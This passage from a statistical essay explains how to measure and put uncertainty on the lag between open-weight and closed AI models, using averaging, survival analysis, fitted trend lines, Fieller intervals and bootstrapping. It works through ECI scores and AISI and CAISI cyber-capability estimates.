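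### Averaging over days

Suppose the follower releases a better model every three months, and each one is four months behind on release day. The running lag rises from four months to seven, drops back to four and starts again. Its average over all days is 5.5 months. In general,

average running lag = release-day lag + G / 2

where G is the interval between follower releases. One analyst could report four months and another 5.5 from the same data without either making a mistake. The first figure describes the follower at its best moments, and the second describes the best follower model available on an ordinary day. A lag quoted for one random day could be anything from four to seven months, with a standard deviation of 0.9 months (G / √12).

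Real intervals are uneven, and this makes the daily average longer:

mean extra lag = E[G²] / (2 × E[G])

Here E means the average over intervals. During an interval of G months, the extra lag rises from zero to G, so it averages G / 2 over those G months and adds G² / 2 to the total. Dividing the total by the combined length of all the intervals gives the formula.

Because the formula squares each interval, long silences dominate. Take three intervals of one, one and seven months. Their average is still three months, but the mean extra lag is 2.8 months instead of 1.5, and the average running lag is 6.8 months instead of 5.5. The seven-month silence accounts for 96% of the extra lag. (Bus passengers know the effect: someone who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long interval than a short one.)

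In the Kimi example, the two release-day lags average 80 days, while the running lag from 27 July to 3 December averages 129 days, more than a month and a half longer. A follower could reduce its daily average by releasing the same progress in smaller steps. If it released a model every month instead of every three, the average in the first example would fall from 5.5 months to 4.5, although each model would still be four months behind when it came out.

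### Averaging over score levels

The first-crossing method in the previous section averages over scores instead of days. The invented table in the first section shows that the two averages can differ for the same models. In it, the follower's models scored 136 in March, 139 on 1 July and 143 on 1 November. The leader reached 140 on 1 January and 145 on 1 May.

The July and November models were both six months behind on release day. Between those releases, the running lag rose from six months to ten, averaging eight. Over the seven whole-number scores from 137 to 143, the average lag is 6.6 months. The lag is ten months at 140, because the follower passed that score only in November, and six months at each of the other six scores.

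An average over days weights each follower model by how long it stayed the best, while an average over score levels weights it by how many points it added. The two averages agree if the leader's frontier rises smoothly and the follower's releases are evenly spaced and equally large. In the example with a release every three months, each release covers scores that the leader passed between four and seven months earlier, so the average over score levels is again 5.5 months.

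A daily average of the lag includes the ongoing wait, while an average over score levels usually leaves out scores the follower has not reached yet.

Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It averaged over score levels for the first estimate and over days for the second, so some or all of the increase could come from that change.

### Three releases behind 148 daily lags

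Epoch AI's May estimate averages 148 daily lags, but only three models set a new open-weight record on the ECI between 1 January and 28 May: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, held the record when the period began. The lags below use exact scores and count from the first closed model with a higher score.

| Period | Best open-weight model | Days | Running lag |
|---|---|---|---|
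| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | 26 | 260 to 285 days |
| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | 70 | 173 to 242 days |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | 13 | 243 to 255 days |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 39 | 153 to 191 days |

Within each row, every day's lag is the previous day's plus one, so the later days add no information. Kimi K2.5 alone supplies almost half of the daily values. The average is 213 days, or seven months. (Epoch AI gives six months for a strict match rule, so its calculation must differ in some detail.)

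With so few releases, the date of a single one can change the average lag substantially. If Moonshot had released K2.6 a month later, the lag would have been 103 days longer on each of 30 days, and the average for the whole period would have risen by three weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April, has no ECI score in the data. If it was better than K2.6, the true average could be lower.

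Epoch AI's bootstrap redraws benchmark scores but keeps release dates fixed, so it does not include this kind of luck. Epoch AI points out that release dates have no measurement error, which is a good reason to keep them fixed when describing those five months. But anyone using the average to estimate the usual gap between the two groups also has to allow for the fact that the dates could have been different, and three releases give little basis for estimating how different.

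### The leader's steps

The follower's releases create the sawtooth, and the leader's releases make the start of the lag uncertain because a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's records. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score of 323 but fell short of K3.1 Pro's 337. Fable 5.1 passed 337 on 1 September.

The public could first use a closed model as good as K3.1 Pro on 1 September, so the release-day lag is exactly 64 days. The data show only that closed developers reached that capability after 9 June and by 1 September, so the lag in capability is between 64 and 148 days. Another closed record during the summer would narrow that range. If a closed developer had an equally strong private model before 9 June, the lag would be longer than 148 days.

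The ranges are narrower for the three open-weight records in Epoch AI's data, because closed records came more often. On release day, Kimi K2.5 was between 173 and 231 days behind, GLM-5.1 between 243 and 301, and Kimi K2.6 between 153 and 195. If every date within a range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the range's width divided by √12, or 12 to 17 days for these three models. The error from the scores is larger, at 0.9 to 1.7 months for one pair of models (see the section on score noise).

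Most published estimates quote only the lower end, which understates the lag by about half the width of the range on average, or three to four weeks for these models. An analyst can instead quote both ends, take the middle, or remove the steps by fitting a line to each frontier (covered in the next section).

### The AI Security Institute's four to seven months

AISI's estimate for cyber skills shows how a few comparator models can determine a lag. Clark (2026) reported the study in *Import AI 465* on 20 July. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

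AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technical person without security training could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight were for experts with ten or more years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. AISI chose these 70 from its full set of 96 to compare the results with older ones. A run on the full set with a larger computing budget led to the same comparator models.

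The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave most models ten runs and averaged how far they got.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
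| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The range of four to seven months therefore comes from GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test, and is not a confidence interval. More tasks and runs would narrow a confidence interval, but they would not narrow AISI's range if GLM-5.2 really is better at short tasks than at long attacks. Each end of the range also has its own error, which the range does not include. With 70 tasks, for example, the choice of tasks alone can give a success rate near 50% a standard error of up to 6 percentage points.

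DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the cyber range is inconsistent with the headline figure. V4-Pro came out seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and did worse, even though Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier when it was released. The leader must therefore have passed V4-Pro's level at least seven months before V4-Pro came out, and the comparison sets no upper limit on the lag.

The estimated lag also depends on the time between the releases of the comparison models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days apart, so matching the later model instead of the earlier one shortens a follower's lag by 2.4 months at once. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble carrying out a long plan. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special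 effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so both lags may be slightly too long.

AISI's figures are release-day lags, and they were already out of date when readers saw them. By 20 July, Opus 4.6 was 5.4 months old and Opus 4.5 was 7.8 months old. Those running lags are more relevant to a defender who wants to know how old the abilities in the best available open-weight model are, unless another model had overtaken GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released as a service, was a candidate, and AISI planned to test it on the same basis once the weights were out.

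AISI also reports that the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. That comparison has the same weakness as Epoch AI's average, because it uses only two models to represent all of 2026. One of them was at least seven months behind on the harder test.

### Scores that the follower has not matched yet

Forward-looking lags measure how long a follower took to match a leader's model. Some leaders' models have not yet been matched. On WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks from earlier sections, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 moved the closed frontier well ahead in late 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not catch up, and neither did an improved R1 in May 2025. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek. After 11 months, no open-weight model had caught up with o1's advance.

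The lag for o1 on that test was therefore censored, meaning that it is known only to exceed 11 months. Leaving it out for lack of an end date would remove one of the longest waits in the data. Entering it as 11 months would be better but would still understate the lag.

The ECI data show how large this bias can be, because some waits that were unfinished in January 2026 had ended by May. The table lists closed-model records from o1 onward and the time until an open-weight model scored at least as high.

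| Closed model | Released | Lag as known on 1 January 2026 | Lag as known on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 220 days | 220 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 122 days | 122 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Over 260 days | 286 days |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Over 205 days | 231 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Over 147 days | 256 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Over 86 days | 195 days |
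| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Over 44 days | Over 191 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Over 21 days | Over 168 days |

An analyst who dropped the unmatched models on 1 January would have averaged two lags and got 171 days. By 28 May, six models had a match, and their average was 218 days. Even if open-weight models had matched the remaining two the next day, the average of all eight would have been 209 days.

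Leaving out scores that haven't been matched yet lowers the average lag, because scores with short lags enter the average sooner. On 1 January, for example, GPT-5 was 147 days old, so the average could have included its score if it was matched after 100 days, but not if matching it took 256 days.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each unfinished wait for as long as it has lasted. At each length of wait t at which a match happened, it multiplies the share still unmatched by

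1 − (matches at t / models whose wait had lasted at least t)

By 1 January, five of the eight closed models had waited at least 122 days, and one of them was matched at 122 days, which leaves 80% unmatched. Two had waited at least 220 days, and one of them was matched at 220 days, which halves the unmatched share to 40%. This is the first time the share falls below half, so the estimated median lag is 220 days. With the data up to 28 May, the median is 231 days, so the January estimate was close, though this was partly luck because it relied on only two matches.

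The method assumes that the unmatched models are no harder to match than the others were at the same age. If the leader's newest models are unusually large jumps, the estimated lag will be too short. The method also treats the matches as separate events, but the six in the table come from three open-weight releases. Qwen3-235B matched the first two closed models on the same day in July 2025, Kimi K2.5 matched the next two, and Kimi K2.6 matched the last two. A bootstrap for the median should therefore resample whole releases, as with first crossings.

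*How far behind are open models?* also left out thresholds that no open-weight model had reached, but this does less harm there because it dated each lag by the release that ended it. The data could include any lag that had ended by May 2026, however long. Such a series is still slow to show a widening gap, because a long lag appears only once it has ended.

### Announcement, access or weights

A release can have several dates. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the launch on 23 October. At first, people could use the model only through Moonshot's app or API. *Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with advances in AI and 3D* (Radar Digital, 2026) gave 4 November as the deadline for releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 if the lag is counted to 23 October, and 64 days behind if it is counted to 4 November.

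Kimi K3 had a similar delay. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) date its release to 16 July, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the arrival of the weights on 27 July. Its release-day lag is 84 days by the first date and 95 by the second.

The later date is the right one for comparing open-weight and closed models, because K3.1 Pro was a closed model until its weights came out. The earlier date is better for comparing Chinese and US developers. Using a lag from one comparison in the other introduces an error of 11 or 12 days for these two models.

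The leading model's announcement and release can be much further apart. OpenAI announced o3 117 days before releasing it. In Epoch AI's 2026 period, o3's date affects the lag only until 26 January, when DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped being the best open-weight model. Even so, counting from o3's announcement instead of its release would raise the average exact-score lag over all 148 days by three weeks.

Sometimes the measured lag depends on which model versions can still be tested. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the earliest version that could still be run on WeirdML dates from June 2023. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on that test in July 2024, which is 13 months after the June version and 16 months after the March release.

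Access dates suit most questions about what people can use. Raschka's rule uses them for both sides, counting from the first day the public could use the closed model to the first day anyone could download the open one. Announcement dates are closer to when a laboratory first had the ability, but only if both sides announce equally early. Counting from the leader's announcement to the release of the follower's weights gives the longest lag, and an analyst who does this should also report the lag between access dates.

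## Estimating the lag from fitted trend lines

Matching compares single models, so one release date or one lucky score can change the estimated lag by months. Analysts can instead fit a straight line to each group's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This method uses every record, removes the steps between releases, and requires no match rule.

If both lines rise by b points a month, then at time t

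leader's score = a_L + b × t

follower's score = a_F + b × t

where a_L and a_F, the intercepts, are the heights of the lines on the starting date. The leader's line reaches a score S at time (S − a_L) / b, and the follower's line reaches it at (S − a_F) / b. Subtracting the first time from the second gives

lag = (a_L − a_F) / b

The score S cancels, so parallel lines are the same number of months apart at every score. The numerator is the vertical distance between the lines, so the lag is again a score gap divided by the slope.

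A fitted lag is usually a little longer than a release-day lag found by matching, because the fitted line smooths out the steps in the leader's record scores. If the leader sets a record every two months, the difference averages about one month.

### Why the interval is lopsided

The lag is calculated by dividing by the slope, so underestimating the slope changes the lag more than overestimating it by the same percentage. A slope that is 20% too low makes the lag 25% too long, but one that is 20% too high makes it only 17% too short.

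Pharmacologists have long had the same problem when comparing a new drug with a standard one. They plot the response against the logarithm of the dose and fit two parallel lines. The horizontal distance between the lines gives the new drug's relative potency. They usually calculate a confidence interval for the potency with Fieller's method, which also works for lags.

Let D be the estimated vertical distance between the lines, and let s_D and s_b be the standard errors of D and of the slope. If the true lag is θ, then D − θ × b should be zero apart from random error. The 90% interval contains every θ for which

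|D − θ × b| ≤ 1.64 × √(s_D² + θ² × s_b²)

This version assumes that the errors in D and b are independent. The right-hand side grows with θ, so random error can account for a larger mismatch at long lags than at short ones, and the interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

The table uses invented trend lines that are 7 points apart and rise by 14 points a year, which gives a lag of six months. The standard error of the 7-point gap is 1.5 points.

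| Standard error of the slope (points a year) | 90% interval, Fieller's method | 90% interval, symmetrical approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 to 8.6 months | 3.6 to 8.4 months |
| 4 | 3.4 to 12 months | 2.5 to 9.5 months |
| 7 | 2.8 to 34 months | 0.6 to 11.4 months |
| 9 | 2.6 months or more, no upper limit | −0.7 to 12.7 months |

The last column gives the estimate plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. That range is misleading when the slope is less than 1.64 times its own standard error, because the data are then consistent with a flat frontier, and two flat lines at different heights never reach the same score.

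With few releases, the interval for a slope can easily include zero. A line fitted to the three open-weight records of early 2026 rises by 12.9 points a year, with a standard error of 5.0. Three records give so little information about the scatter that the 90% interval extends 6.3 standard errors, or 31 points a year, on each side. That interval includes zero, so a lag estimated from this slope alone would have no upper limit.

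### About seven months on the ECI

Epoch AI's score gap for January to May 2026 is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. At 14 points a year, that converts to a lag of 6.9 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 9.4 months.

That range leaves out uncertainty in the slope. If the slope is uncertain by 2.5 points a year either way, as in Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate, applying Fieller's condition to each side widens the range to 5.5–10 months.

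The scores that Epoch AI published in May also allow a proper fit of two parallel lines, one to the records set by closed models and one to those set by open-weight models. Ten closed models set records between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and six open-weight models did so between the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the records and their lines, gives a shared slope of 10.8 points a year and a vertical distance of 6.5 points between the lines. The lag is the horizontal distance between them, which is 7.3 months, with a 90% interval from 5.9 to 8.8.

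Epoch AI's six-month estimate, based on exact matching, is within the error of both calculations. Its four-month estimate comes from counting statistical ties as matches, which is never part of fitting a trend line.

The release-day lags by exact score of the three open-weight records in 2026 averaged 190 days, or 6.2 months. Adding half the time between the leader records on either side of each score raises the average to 216 days, or 7.1 months, almost the same as the fitted lag. Most of the difference between the seven-month and four-month estimates therefore comes from the tie rule.

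### Lines that are not parallel

The calculation above forced both lines to have the same slope. When the lines are fitted separately, the closed records rise by 12.3 points a year and the open-weight records by 8.6. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real for that year.

With slopes b_L and b_F, the score no longer cancels:

lag at S = (S − a_F) / b_F − (S − a_L) / b_L

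There is now a different lag at every score:

| ECI score | Leader's line reaches it | Follower's line reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | April 2025 | October 2025 | 5.9 months |
| 148 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 150 | August 2025 | March 2026 | 7.6 months |
| 152 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 8.4 months |

The 7.3-month lag is a kind of average over these scores. Each extra point adds about 13 days to the lag, so anyone who quotes the figure should say which scores it covers.

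Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has slopes that differ in the opposite direction. Mozilla fitted lines to METR's time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Horizons grow exponentially, so the lines are straight only on a logarithmic scale, and the slope is one doubling per doubling time. The conversion to months becomes

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths)

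Mozilla gives a lag of about 4.4 months and derives from it that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do. The lag can also be calculated from that ratio. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is 0.80 doublings (log₂ 1.74), which take 4.4 months.

In the same fit, the time horizon of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would need only 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. If both trends continued, the lines would meet after about 11 months, at a time horizon of about 46 hours if closed models start from the 12 hours that Mozilla gives for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not confirm the crossing.

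Mozilla calls its computation a "simplified reproduction" and gives no uncertainty interval for the lag. If the ratio of 1.74 were exact but the doubling time for closed models were off by up to one month either way, the lag could be between 3.6 and 5.2 months. An error in the ratio would widen that range.

### Which models and which years to fit

A line fitted to all models measures something different from a line fitted to the records, because it would depend heavily on how many small models each side released. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day as GPT-5, with ECI scores of 145.59 and 140.95. Adding these two to the ten closed records in the fit above cuts the estimated lag from 7.3 months to 5.3, although the closed frontier is unchanged.

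Fitting only records avoids this but leaves few data points. Lucky scores are also more likely to set records, which raises both lines (the winner's curse). The errors are not independent, because a lucky record prevents the next few models from counting as records. The interval of 5.9 to 8.8 months does not account for this dependence and is probably too narrow.

The starting date matters because frontiers do not rise at a constant rate for long. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the ECI frontier now rises by 15.5 points a year, it rose by about 8 points a year before the change. A gap of 8 points is therefore a lag of about six months at the new rate and about a year at the old one, and a single line fitted to both periods gives an estimate between the two.

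A follower that repeats the leader's path reaches the bend later. If it is six months behind and both lines start on the date of the leader's bend, the follower's line includes six months of slow progress from before its own bend, which makes its slope look too low. Starting each line at the group's own bend is better, if the analyst can tell where it is.

In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted each country's line only to models that beat every earlier model from that country, starting from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason step by step.

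### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4

Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had used a four-step method with fitted trend lines to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier.

1. It gathered results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each field had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within a field.
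2. It fitted an item response model like the one behind the ECI, but without a separate steepness for each benchmark.
3. It expressed capability on an Elo-style scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.
4. It fitted least-squares lines to the frontier models of the US and China, and read off a distance of roughly eight months.

Matching gives a similar estimate. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is also close, at seven months.

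CAISI didn't publish the slopes or an interval for its eight-month estimate, but it did publish 95% intervals for individual scores. V4 scored 800 ± 28, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before V4, scored 1260 ± 28. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the US frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error corresponds to about half a month.

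The choice of benchmarks matters far more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look worse. They included several that DeepSeek hadn't reported, and V4 did worse on some of these. A confidence interval around CAISI's estimate would not have covered the six-month difference between the two results.

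In July, CAISI added a shaded Working–Hotelling band around each line. The band covers the entire true line with 95% confidence, so it is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which covers the line's height on a single date. For a line fitted to ten records, the band is about 30% wider at each date.

A horizontal slice through the leader's band at the follower's score gives a range of dates when the leader's line could have reached that score. The lag also depends on the error in the follower's line, but measuring from the far edge of one band to the far edge of the other would exaggerate the total error, for the same reason that comparing separate confidence intervals does.

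### Fitted lags in cyber skills

In *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) described a study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier in offensive hacking. Lyptus used 291 tasks and had ten security professionals help estimate how long each would take a human expert. It then measured the time horizon of models from GPT-2 onward.

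Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag is also 5.7 months. If Lyptus measured the lag from the trend line since 2024, GLM-5's horizon was half as long as that line predicted for a frontier model. On the line since 2019, the same factor of two would be a lag of 9.8 months, so the choice of starting year alone could add about four months.

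The two newest closed models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, could handle tasks of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, which put them above both lines. GLM-5 was therefore further behind those models than behind the trend. Clark gives no interval for the lag and does not explain how Lyptus calculated it.

The computing budget could affect the estimated lag even more than the fitted line. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the faster rate. A larger budget would increase the lag only if GLM-5 gained less from it than GPT-5.3 Codex did.

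Slopes in this field have also changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that its measure of cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the measure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the new trend. A developer with half the leader's horizon would have been 8 months behind by the first estimate and 4.7 months behind by the second, even if neither developer's models had changed.

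Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that the trend line for open-weight models is about 8 months behind the one for closed models, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. They combined twelve security benchmarks and included only closed and open-weight models that had set a record among models of their kind since 2024. Their least-squares fit gives each benchmark its own offset, so easy and hard tests can share a trend even though their scores differ.

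Using many benchmarks should make the slope more certain, and the range is in fact nearly symmetrical. It overlaps with AISI's matching estimate of four to seven months only between 5.4 and 7 months.

A fitted lag reacts slowly to a new release because one model is only one point among many. Lbath and colleagues note that CAISI placed the open-weight GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, about four months behind the US frontier. That is half their own fitted lag. The shorter lag could mean that open-weight models were catching up or that GLM-5.3 was an unusually good release. It could also reflect different tests, since Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. For a question about the best model available today, matching that model is more useful than fitting a line through two years of records.

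### Extrapolating the lag itself

Some analysts fit a line to the lags instead of the scores. In June, Dborin (2026) did this in *Prediction* for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the line, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used that date in the title but warned against believing it.

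The warning came from repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had risen moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The average lag across all 18 had hardly changed, staying just under five months.

The time until a lag reaches zero is another ratio, the present lag divided by the rate at which it shrinks. Fieller's problem therefore applies here too, and it is worse because the rate is usually small and uncertain. For the flat average, the rate is so close to zero that the line gives no useful date.

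A shrinking lag also requires the follower to improve faster than the leader did. If the lag falls by c months each month, the follower has to cover 1 + c months of the leader's past progress each month. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the same index in mid-June. For the lag to reach zero by 3 December, open-weight developers would have had to cover about 1.6 months of closed developers' past progress every month. Even then, the lag can reach zero only on a day when the best open-weight model is at least as good as every closed one, and a smooth trend line doesn't show whether that is true on a given day.

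The early lags in the series are also less reliable than the later ones. The Intelligence Index uses benchmarks that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order is noisy. These early lags still have a large effect on the slope of a fitted line, because the points at the start and end of a series influence it most.

On 3 December, Raschka counted the best open-weight model as 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index, a different index from the same company, so his count is not a strict test of Dborin's line. On a later version of the Intelligence Index, Mozilla reported that the top four models on 1 September were all closed and that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. Dborin's extrapolation therefore probably underestimated the lag by about three months, while the flat average of just under five months would have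 overestimated it by nearly two months on Raschka's index.

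## Working out the total uncertainty of a quoted lag

An error budget lists each source of error in an estimate and its size, so the analyst can see which sources matter and how to combine them. The example here is the four-month average lag that Edwards and Emberson found for Epoch AI in May 2026. Their published interval covers only the score gap in points.

Some of the sizes below require recomputing the lag. Epoch AI published each model's score but not the refits behind its tie rule, so the recalculation uses a fixed margin of two points instead. Over the estimate's 148 days, this gives a lag of 4.3 months, which is close enough.

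| Source of error | Size in months | Effect on the four months | In the published interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rule | 2 | Exact scores lengthen it to six | No |
| Choice of date | Up to 2 | Shorter or longer | No |
| Score errors | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either way | Yes, but in points |
| Index refits with new data | 0.3 to 0.7 | Either way | No |
| Release dates | 0.5 to 0.7 | Either way | No |
| Winner's curse | 0.3 to 0.6 | Makes it too long | No |

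Score errors add less uncertainty to the average lag than the 0.9 to 1.7 months for a single pair of models, because the average includes four open-weight models. If their errors are independent, and each model is weighted by the number of days it held the record, the standard error of the average is √(26² + 70² + 13² + 39²) / 148, or 0.58 times that of one model. This gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.0 months. Epoch AI's interval for the score gap suggests the upper end, because it is four points wide, which implies a standard error of 1.2 points, or 1.0 months at the frontier's usual pace.

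The estimate of uncertainty from refits comes from how far Kimi K2.6's score moved between Epoch AI's May and September data. It fell by 0.6 points relative to GPT-5 and 1.5 points relative to GPT-5.2 Pro, equal to 0.5 and 1.3 months. Averaging over the four models reduces this uncertainty just as it reduces the score errors. Part of the movement probably came from new results correcting score errors, so the budget may count some of that error twice.

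The winner's curse contributes nine to 17 days, the range estimated earlier for US and Chinese models. A bootstrap described below gives the contribution from release dates.

### Combining the random errors

Score errors, refits and release dates are random. Different test questions or slightly different release dates could have moved the lag either way, and there is no reason for all three to push in the same direction. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares. With values near the middle of each range,

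√(0.75² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.1 months

Adding the errors together would give 1.85 months, which is too much because it assumes that they are all in the same direction. The largest error accounts for most of the total uncertainty, so removing the refit error completely would only reduce the total from 1.1 months to 1.0.

With a standard error of 1.1 months, the 90% interval around Epoch AI's four-month estimate extends 1.8 months to either side, from 2.2 to 5.8 months. The lowest values in the table give 2.7 to 5.3 months, and the highest give 1.7 to 6.3.

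The winner's curse has a known direction, so it should be corrected for separately instead of being included under the square root. The correction would move the whole interval down by about half a month. Two other biases make the lag look too short. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI points out that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. There is no reliable estimate of either bias in months, but the tuning bias could be larger than anything in the table, given the four-month difference between private and public benchmarks in Ihle's study.

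### Showing the choices side by side

Unlike random errors, the effects of the match rule and the date would not cancel with more data. An analyst who counts ties as matches will get a shorter lag every time. Putting the two-month difference under the square root would hide this and centre the interval on a number that no rule gives.

It is better to show the results together. The table uses Epoch AI's May scores and counts each lag in months from the first closed model that scored higher by more than the margin.

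| Match rule | Average on three release days | Average over all 148 days | On 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Within 1 point | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Within 2 points | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Within 3 points | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The same scores and release dates can give a lag of anywhere from 3.1 to 7.0 months. The range is even wider if the lag is measured on a single day. With a two-point margin, the lag was 5.7 months on 26 January and 2.3 months the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

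Averaging the twelve lags would not give a better estimate, because the result would depend on how many strict and loose rules the analyst happened to include. Each lag measures something slightly different and has its own random error.

For Epoch AI's own two figures, that means about 2 to 6 months if ties count as matches, and about 4 to 8 months by exact score. These ranges depend heavily on assumed inputs. Only the score error has a published counterpart. The refit error comes from the movements of a few models, and the calculation treats the four open-weight models as independent even though several of them are compared with the same closed models. But even with the lowest inputs, the interval is more than two and a half months wide.

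### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

The hand calculation treats the errors as separate, but they interact. For example, a small change in score can change which model holds the record, and so which release date goes into the lag. A bootstrap of the whole procedure accounts for these interactions automatically.

1. Redraw the benchmark scores with replacement and refit the index.
2. Find both frontiers again, using every model. A model that narrowly missed the record in the original data may hold it in this refit.
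3. Apply the match rule and compute the lag for each day.
4. Put the daily lags into blocks, one for each open-weight model that held the record. Redraw whole blocks with replacement, and average all the days in them.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the averages is the interval.
6. Do it all again for each match rule and date convention, and report the intervals separately.

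A single refit gives each model only one score, so it can't show which differences are significant. Before applying the tie rule in step 3, the analyst can estimate the standard error of each difference from the full set of refits and use it as that pair's margin.

The redrawn scores also contain new noise on top of the original noise, so the winner's curse affects them twice. If the average bootstrap lag is half a month longer than the original lag, the original is probably also about half a month too long.

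Step 4 is simple enough to do by hand for the May data. With the two-point margin, the blocks are:

| Best open-weight model | Days in the period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 160 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 105 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 146 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39 | 149 days |

One possible draw has Kimi K2.5 twice, GLM-5.1 once and Kimi K2.6 once, for an average of 116 days. There are only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws, so random sampling is unnecessary. The middle 90% of the averages run from 111 to 155 days, or 3.6 to 5.1 months, with a standard deviation of 0.5 months. Matching by exact score gives an interval of 6.2 to 8.5 months.

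These intervals cover only chance variation in the releases, because the scores stay fixed, and they are too narrow even for that. A bootstrap can only reuse what happened, so no draw can include a follower that releases nothing for six months or a surprise like DeepSeek's R1. No draw can average more than 160 days either, because no block does.

The interval is also too narrow because there are so few blocks. With n blocks, the bootstrap's standard deviation is about √((n − 1) / n) times what it should be, which makes it 13% too small for four blocks. The usual multiplier of 1.64 is also too small, since four values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Student's t-distribution allows for this and gives a multiplier of 2.35. With both corrections, the interval widens from 3.6–5.1 months to 3.0–5.6.

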